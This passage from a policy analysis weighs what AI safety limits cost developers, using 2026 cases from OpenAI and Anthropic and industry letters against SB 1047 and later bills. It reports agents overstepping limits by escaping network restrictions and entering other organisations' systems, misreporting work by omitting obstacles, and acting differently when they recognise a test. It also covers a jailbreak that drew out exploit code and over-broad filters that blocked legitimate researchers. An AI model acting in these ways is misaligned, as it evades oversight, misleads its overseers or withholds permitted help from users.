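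OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", the tendency of an AI to stop before completing a task, and the same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become better at finishing difficult work. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

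Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, but gave no new release date. OpenAI did not use the problem to argue against red lines, though it could have been the start of a strong case. If persistence and overreach always came together, a rule against overreach would remove much of what makes an agent valuable.

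OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to its cheaper model for everyday work, at its developer conference, which began the day after the announcement. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* describes the sequence. Customers with harder tasks could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for customers' "hardest projects". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also charged developers 20% less for it.

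The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore a delay, though in late September it was reasonable to think the product was lost. Its successor, which OpenAI sells for the same kind of work, arrived 17 to 47 days after the shelved model was due, depending on when in October that model would have launched. The comparisons that IBTimes UK reports are between the successor and GPT-6 Astra, so the shelved model may have been able to do something its successor cannot, such as work unattended for longer. But OpenAI does not seem to have mentioned any such ability.

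It is less clear how completely OpenAI fixed the problem. According to the safety document OpenAI published with the new models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how closely a model acts on people's intentions), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in its successor, or OpenAI may have been more willing to accept it.

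Matching GPT-6 Astra is also a debatable standard. OpenAI had described that model as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A stricter judge than OpenAI might have made customers wait considerably longer for GPT-6.2 Astra.

However, not all of the delay was due to safety. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held it back.

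### The pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training and testing in 2026 after agents got past restrictions on their network access and, in several cases, entered other organisations' systems without permission.

OpenAI's first pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks. It applied to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to allow more safety testing.

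In late September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. Mint notes that the incident behind this second pause did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the shelving were separate decisions, although they came within days of each other. The pause probably lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), which calls the pause brief, said on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

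Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For several weeks it stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and it halted external cyber evaluations. It later delayed pretraining a new model by six weeks as a separate precaution.

Neither company seems to have quantified its losses from these pauses or named a product that they prevented. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI measured, its index rises by about half a point in two weeks and just over two points in eight. The pauses probably reduced progress by less than that, because each one left some of the company's other work running.

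OpenAI's investors do not seem to have been very alarmed. Bloomberg reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, but Bloomberg does not attribute this to the pauses.

### From a company's own limit to an international rule

A limit that a company sets for itself can burden it more or less than a rule that applies to everyone, so these episodes don't establish that an international red line would occasionally delay developers by a few weeks.

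Holding back a model voluntarily can cost a company more than following a rule that also binds its competitors. While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic was free to compete for the same business customers. OpenAI's standard was also broader than the proposed red lines on replication and shutdown. The reported faults that led OpenAI to shelve the model did not include copying itself or refusing to be turned off, so those red lines would not have covered them.

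A self-imposed limit can cost a company less than an international rule because the company decides what counts as meeting it. OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, judged the results and released a model that was still somewhat worse at reporting obstacles. Under an international rule, officials might make that decision, and they would have less reason to hurry. Companies also tend to volunteer for limits they think they can afford, so the limits they have accepted are weak evidence of what other limits would cost them.

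The largest difference would come from a demand for proof like the one the Beijing scientists proposed. Suppose that a regulator wants evidence that an agent will almost never copy itself without permission, and the developer runs *n* test tasks without seeing it happen. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open, which is approximately

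*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 30,000 clean tests, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one task in 10,000. Within that limit, a service that handled ten million tasks a day could have up to 1,000 violations daily. To lower the limit to one task in a billion, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. According to OpenAI's safety document, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, running more of the same tests will not prove how it behaves in actual use.

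A developer could rely on containment instead. An agent with no connection to other computers cannot copy itself to them, and OpenAI chose a similar approach when it cut off internet access before resuming training. This works well for a model in training or an agent that edits documents on a single machine. But an agent that books travel or buys supplies has to reach outside systems to do its job. If a regulator accepted only complete isolation as proof that an agent could not copy itself, developers would have to withdraw such agents. That would be a specific loss, because developers could name both the product and the requirement that ruled it out. They do not seem to have made this argument publicly, even though it is stronger than most of the objections they have made.

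## Help with weapons and the cost of withholding it

No frontier developer seems to have argued that it should be free to sell help with weapons. Amodei ranks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses as the easiest international agreement to reach, and Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt a model that posed an imminent risk involving a biological weapon. Developers say the drawbacks of withholding such help include filters that block legitimate users, functions that only vetted customers can use, and delayed model releases.

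Cybersecurity is a partial exception. A bank has to attack its own defences to test them, so honest security teams will pay for the same skills that criminals want. Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to buy a biological weapon design, although biologists need much of the knowledge behind one.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic does not seem to have published an estimate of the sales it gave up. Amodei's later remark about losing part of a lead of several months comes closest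 to one.

Most customers waited about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group, both at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, because a filter that lets through only what is clearly safe is harder to trick.

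In the company's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that the filter was right to stop, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a rate of wrongful refusals. The figure is also an average over all customers, so it could be below 5% even if biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the filter stepped in every time. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers at launch, and Anthropic acknowledged within days that many users found the safeguards too broad.

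Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) comes closest to naming a specific loss. After Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most of the gain was in everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, so it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

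A pharmaceutical company that wanted to design drugs with Fable 5 therefore lost the function it would have bought the model for. Anthropic's claims in its launch announcement suggest that this function was valuable. Anthropic's protein designers said that Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster, and in blind comparisons its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Neither figure can be used to estimate how many medicines were delayed or lost.

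Anthropic also said it had accepted the loss because holding Fable 5 back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed it for everyone "by weeks or months". Restricting biologists so that other customers would not have to wait probably cost the company less than a delay would have, but it was no better for the biologists.

Interventions on cyber requests also fell. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Part of that drop came from a more lenient rule rather than a more accurate filter, because Anthropic had begun to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The model still could not write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or carry out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission. Like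 the 85% figure, the 60% is a relative change without a published starting point, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest requests the filters still block.

Because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, the difference between their test scores roughly measures what the safeguards take away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% and 74.6% for the November versions. An ordinary customer might not notice either gap. The scores are a much poorer measure of what a virologist loses, because the classifiers may redirect most of a virologist's requests.

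Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions, which troubled even customers who had no interest in biology or hacking. The company said this carried "real costs for us with customers". According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many firms, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account, and let eligible firms use Fable without retention until the system was ready. It gave no figure for the business it had lost in the meantime.

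### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk in September 2026. The company judged its safeguards adequate for that level and sold the model to the public, but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group. A security firm outside that group could buy Astra for other work, but not for the firm's most advanced attack tests.

OpenAI does not seem to have published how many customers wanted those functions and could not get them, how often the public version refuses legitimate security work, or how much revenue it gave up. It has been more open about the burden on biology, though no more precise. OpenAI acknowledges on a help page about its access programme for life scientists that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. Selected institutions can get more detailed answers on sensitive subjects after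 OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and planned work. They also need a service agreement with OpenAI, so a scientist working alone cannot qualify.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI chose those restrictions themselves, but the American government imposed a much blunter one on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

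The official reason was national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) relayed reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China.

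Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account of the same jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, the jailbreak provided no uplift, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but it named the models it used.

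The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, though the company did not say how many more. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

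Anthropic apologised to its customers but did not say what the shutdown had cost. It objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is presumably the number of people who could have used Fable 5, not the number who did in its first three days.

A ceiling on the lost revenue is easy to calculate. Anthropic's S-1 reports $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, an average run rate of about $33 billion a year. The models were unavailable for at most 19 days. If Anthropic had earned nothing at all in that time, it would have lost

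$33 billion × 19/365 ≈ $1.7 billion.

Revenue was growing, so a day in June brought in more than the average day. Doubling the average rate to allow for this gives about $3.4 billion. That allowance is generous, because revenue growing at a steady pace would reach twice its average by the end of June only if it had started from zero in January.

The true figure must be far below this ceiling. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed on sale, as Fortune (2026) noted, and customers who switched to them kept paying. Many subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, and their plans still included everything else. Few firms can have come to depend on the model in three days, and some of the work they had planned for it could wait until July. The ceiling does leave out any customers who moved to a rival and stayed there, or who decided that an American model could be withdrawn suddenly.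 Anthropic does not seem to have estimated those losses either.

The four tests give these results for the restrictions on each model:

| Case | Product | Wording | Substitute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld | Yes, a finished model | No, Anthropic's own decision | No, Fable 5 followed in about two months | No revenue figure |
| Fable 5's biology filter | Yes, professional biology and drug development | No, Anthropic's own filter | Partly, since Opus is weaker at biology | Relative changes only |
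| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits | Yes, its strongest cyber functions | No, OpenAI's own threshold | No explanation found | No figure found |
| The export order | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, the bar on foreign nationals | Yes, Anthropic could not check nationality in time | A number of users, but no revenue |

The export order is the only one of the four cases in which a company identified both a product that was taken off the market and the wording of the outside rule that removed it. But customers had the product back within three weeks, and the rule was very different from a red line on weapons because it excluded people by nationality, regardless of what they wanted to do. A French accountant lost access to Fable 5 in June, whereas a red line would have let her keep using it for spreadsheets and stopped an American asking for help with a nerve agent.

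Anthropic's broader objection to the order concerns the standard of proof, and is more relevant to red lines. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The Beijing scientists list rigorous testing among the ways to demonstrate safety, so they might accept evidence that falls short of a guarantee. But a regulator who demanded a guarantee that no jailbreak would ever work could probably not approve Fable 5 or any of its competitors.

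That is a serious objection to the strictest burden of proof, and Anthropic made it about a product it was selling. In June, however, the government let Fable 5 return with a filter that was very good but not perfect. It eventually applied a standard that a developer could meet, which weakens the prediction of a general halt.

### What a narrow ban would cost

A narrow ban on help with weapons would arguably cost developers almost nothing, because they already forbid such help in their own policies, have built filters to prevent it, and sell to the public with those filters switched on. A law that required the same thing would therefore lose them few sales, and it would stop a careless rival from attracting customers by filtering less. Anthropic seems to see an advantage in this, since it ended its account of the export order by asking for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier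 developers.

A filter can screen a request but not the reason for it, so a dangerous request and a valuable one can look the same. Anthropic points out that anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. These examples illustrate the problem, but neither is a product that a red line has prevented, because both kinds of work are much older than these models.

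Even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people, because they far outnumber people planning weapons. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning a weapon, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks only 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop about ten dangerous ones and 10,000 legitimate ones. The developer could loosen the filter to block fewer legitimate requests, but it would then miss more dangerous ones. So even if the ban is narrow, the filter needed to enforce it is broad, and it mostly burdens scientists and security teams who never wanted a weapon.

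The usual reply is that when a request does not reveal a person's purpose, the developer can check who is asking and give access to those it has vetted. Anthropic exempted some users from an earlier set of filters after checking by hand that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and protected their information. It now has one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. By November it was selling Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in both fields for $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words), compared with $10 for Fable 5 in June. A vaccine laboratory that passes the checks regains most of the help that the public filter blocks.

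The recovery has been slow and incomplete. On 9 June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. By 27 August it had only just enrolled the first participants, and other professional biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first. A graduate student or a small foreign laboratory may be doing equally good work but have no compliance department to prove it. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many applied, let alone how many were eligible in every respect except their paperwork, which would be the most useful figure.

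Vetting also helps only if the rule permits it. The Beijing statement makes no exception for authorised users, and Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. A regulator who read the statement literally might conclude that Anthropic could not offer the model with weaker safeguards even to vetted biologists.

Anthropic could use this to argue that a red line with no exception for authorised research would cause a specific loss, that of Mythos for life scientists. The company already has evidence that its Opus models are not as good at the work, so it would only need to add how many laboratories use the product and what they pay. It does not seem to have made this argument, and a proponent of red lines could answer most of it by adding the exception.

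## Trade associations, investors and the general cost to innovation

Trade associations and venture investors have made much broader claims about the cost of AI limits than most developers have. They gave their most detailed reasons in 2024 letters opposing California's Senate Bill 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could help create weapons of mass destruction or enable mass-casualty attacks, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down.

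The bill archived in ETO AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have forbidden very little outright. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it in an analysis as prohibiting the use of a model "only in extreme cases", such as an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. But the bill dealt with both weapons and the control of AI models, and its opponents had a published text to quote, so if they expected it to end a product, they had good reason to name that product.

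### Open models

Opponents of California's SB 1047 said it would hurt open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, sent a letter signed by more than 130 founders, arguing that the bill's shutdown requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that work with open models, explained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer cannot halt a copy someone else has downloaded. Meta's Rob Sherman told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it would discourage the release of open models like Meta's Llama. He also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats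 trying to regulate AI*.

These letters name a specific loss by identifying a product and the wording that threatened it. They explain less well why a substitute would not work. The AI Alliance said smaller companies depend on open models from larger ones, but it did not explain why those companies could not use a smaller open model or one on the developer's servers. One good reason would be that a company needs to alter the weights itself.

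These claims are weakest on the size of the cost. The AI Alliance cited over a million downloads of Llama 3 and more than 600 models derived from it, but acknowledged that no open model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* likewise pointed out that the bill would not apply to the Llama models Meta had released that week. The download figure therefore counts people who would have kept access to the models they had downloaded.

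Still, the threat to future open models was not remote. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, put the largest Llama model above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cited growth in training computation of 4.1 times a year. At that rate, an open model would have reached the bill's threshold within

log(10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵)) ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 0.85 years,

or about ten months.

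The bill could have made such a model impossible, depending on how one phrase was interpreted. At one stage it defined a full shutdown as stopping "all covered models and covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Wiener thought the last four words limited the whole duty to models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz thought they limited only the derivatives, so a developer would need an off switch even for an original model it had given away. The wording allows either reading, and a cautious lawyer would have worried about Andreessen Horowitz's.

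The AI Alliance asked for a small amendment that could remove the problem by limiting developers' obligations to cases where they had control. By the time the bill reached the governor, the duty covered only models that companies "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

That amendment did not answer the objection that the bill's opponents had about liability. In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that liability would prevent the open release of large models, because a developer could be liable for the result if someone downloaded its model and trained it further on weapons data the developer had never used. They compared this to making an engine builder guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car.

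Liability can make a product too expensive to release even if the law doesn't forbid it. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, opponents acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that it would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. A legislator would need estimates of the liability and of what an open model earns to judge that prediction, and neither this coalition nor CalChamber's seems to have given them. CalChamber also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed if a developer "cannot totally eliminate" the possibility of harm. Courts would probably have said yes, because the bill by then required "reasonable care", which does not usually mean eliminating all risk.

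Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) raised the same worry about open models while supporting the bill's goals. Their concern is more persuasive than the same concern from groups that wanted the whole bill to fail, although Hugging Face had a commercial interest in open models.

A red line on weapons with a strict demand for proof would make the problem harder to solve. NVCA (2024), the association of American venture capital firms, objected that no developer can certify that a model is free of hazards "even if someone removes all the protections". That seems right for an open model that contains dangerous knowledge, so such a rule would probably end the open release of any model capable enough to help a weapon-maker. Of the losses the letters name, this one has the best support. Proponents of red lines may accept it, since a model that anyone can turn into a weapons adviser is close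 to what they want to prevent.

### The other objections to SB 1047

Most of the remaining objections were about how the bill would work as law. Andreessen Horowitz complained of vague definitions, new lawsuits and a requirement that executives describe a model's risks under penalty of perjury. It predicted that lawyers would tell start-ups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists less informative. That is plausible, since the risk factors companies list for investors have become less informative in the same way. The firm also said that a developer could not know before training whether the bill would cover its model. But coverage depended on computing power and cost, and a company about to spend $100 million on a training run has surely estimated both.

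It also argued that hackers could exploit an off switch much as they exploit a back door in encryption. This objection applies to a red line about shutdown when a model runs on other people's computers, because a remote off switch would then be a back door. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers without one. Nvidia made the same argument in August 2025 about proposals to put remote off switches in its chips, which some people want as a way to enforce AI rules. Nvidia was concerned about security and trust in American technology.

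The opponents did not claim that customers needed the help with weapons that a red line would forbid. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. If so, a ban on helping with them would hardly deprive anyone of a legitimate product. The disagreement was about whether developers should share responsibility with the criminals. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight groups including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom likewise wanted the law to punish misuse rather than regulate model development, and called the weapons risk "theoretical".

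Some opponents attacked standards stricter than the bill's. NVCA quoted a requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had quoted a weaker standard of "reasonable assurance", which under the bill did not mean full or practical certainty, so NVCA seems to have been objecting to an earlier draft. The following year, CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still said the bill sought to make developers "guarantee" that their models would never cause certain harms.

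Only companies that broke the law would be fined. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the fine would be up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, which comes to maximums of $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. CalChamber (2024) warned of "many millions".

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote in March 2024 that the bill threatened advances in treating Alzheimer's disease, lessons in which students talk to historical figures, and new possibilities for film-makers. It also quoted a clause that counted abilities a model would have only after outside experts had modified it, and predicted that the clause would stop the development of covered models. But it did not show that the benefits it listed depended on covered models. Chatbots that the bill did not cover could already play historical figures,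 and the association did not explain why an Alzheimer's treatment would need a model above the threshold.

Others made only general claims. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, said in a May 2024 coalition letter that uncertainty about the standards would discourage innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill could hinder small businesses' use of open models. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, in that OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the rules on weapons but did not say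 that developers could not follow them.

OpenAI also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California". Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), gave the example of Meta withholding its most advanced multimodal models from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple, which had held back AI features there. Both companies did withhold actual products, but the European law that concerned Apple was about competition between technology companies, so Apple's decision is weak evidence of how a safety rule would affect product releases.

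The evidence that companies would leave California was thin. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to moves and new sites by Tesla, HP and Apple that all came years before the bill. Wiener recalled that companies had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and The Markup quoted him as saying it "did not happen". NVCA's figures fit his account better than its warning, because the state's AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, after the privacy law passed.

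In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Governor Gavin Newsom mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but he also objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, had predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and by mid-2025 Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had taken the lead in open models anyway. The bill might have made the American position worse, but a rival's success is poor evidence of how much a safety rule would harm American developers.

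### The EU Code and later state laws

Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty, went well beyond the AI Act and would hold back frontier models in Europe, along with the European companies that build on them. He did not name a model that Meta would have to withdraw or a provision that would force it to do so.

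xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that deals with loss of control. It objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation, particularly those on copyright. For xAI, at least, the control provisions do not seem to have been the expensive part.

Companies warn their investors about AI laws in similarly general terms. Meta said in its annual report for 2024 that it might have to spend resources adjusting its products if countries' AI laws differed. In its report for the 2024 financial year, Microsoft listed legal liability under new AI legislation among the possible consequences of flawed AI systems. Neither warning shows how likely the company thought the cost was.

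California's next attempt, SB 53, had no shutdown requirement and relied mainly on disclosure. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, and Anthropic supported it. The changes listed in the analysis include cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and keeping assessments of models used only inside a company confidential. Chamber of Progress had also opposed the 2024 bill, which did have a shutdown requirement, so that requirement was probably not the deciding reason for its opposition.

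By 2026 a common complaint was that states were making different rules. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed a draft federal law that June as a way to avoid a "patchwork of conflicting state regulation". Conflicting rules add compliance costs, which a single national or international red line would reduce. When Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to relax federal rules for AI companies, NetChoice praised him for recognising the risks of "heavy-handed government regulation", again without mentioning a product.

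Leading the Future is a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for frontier developers. The fund argued that such state laws would slow American progress and help China. New York passed the law, which takes effect in January 2027.

### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

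On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much broader limit. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks.

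That definition gave the industry an unusually good opportunity to name a loss. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and that Brockman said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A lawyer could have argued that the bill covers a system equal to people at a broad range of tasks, and would therefore outlaw a product that had just gone on sale. OpenAI could then have estimated the revenue it would lose.

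In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He did not name a treatment or explain why developing one would require a system the bill would ban. His warning that China would not stop is a claim of competitive loss. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but Castro did not discuss whether these could work.

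Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands. This provision is the closest to the scientists' red lines, and Castro did not specifically object to it. NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress do not seem to have published replies to the bill. They may have thought it had little chance of passing.

The table classifies fifteen statements by the main cost they claim.

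| Who and when | Rule | Cost claimed | Main kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, March 2024 | SB 1047 | A halt to covered models, and threats to advances in medicine, education and film | General innovation cost |
| SIIA coalition, May 2024 | SB 1047 | Unclear standards would discourage innovation | General innovation cost |
| Meta, June 2024 | SB 1047 | Fewer open models like Llama | Named loss |
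| Y Combinator, 2024 | SB 1047, shutdown | A ban in effect on open-source AI | Named loss |
| AI Alliance, 2024 | SB 1047, shutdown | No open models above the threshold | Named loss |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 | SB 1047, several clauses | Legal costs for start-ups, and developers leaving California | Compliance cost |
| NVCA, August 2024 | SB 1047, certification | A burden on small teams, and start-ups moving away | Compliance cost |
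| OpenAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 as a state law | Slower innovation and departing engineers | General innovation cost |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Less use of open models by small businesses | General innovation cost |
| CalChamber coalition, August 2024 | SB 1047, liability | No open release of large models | Named loss |
| R Street Institute coalition, with NetChoice, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Compliance costs and less investment | General innovation cost |
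| Meta, July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Frontier models held back in Europe | General innovation cost |
| Leading the Future, 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Slower American progress and an advantage for China | Competitive loss |
| TechNet, June 2026 | Differing state laws | The burden of conflicting rules | Compliance cost |
| ITIF, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | Slower medicine and science, and an advantage for China | General innovation cost |

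All four named losses concern large open models. Three of the four speakers blamed the shutdown or liability rules, and Meta blamed the obligations on open-source providers more generally. None complained that the bill would stop a model from copying itself, improving itself or helping with weapons.

### Whether limits protect the largest companies

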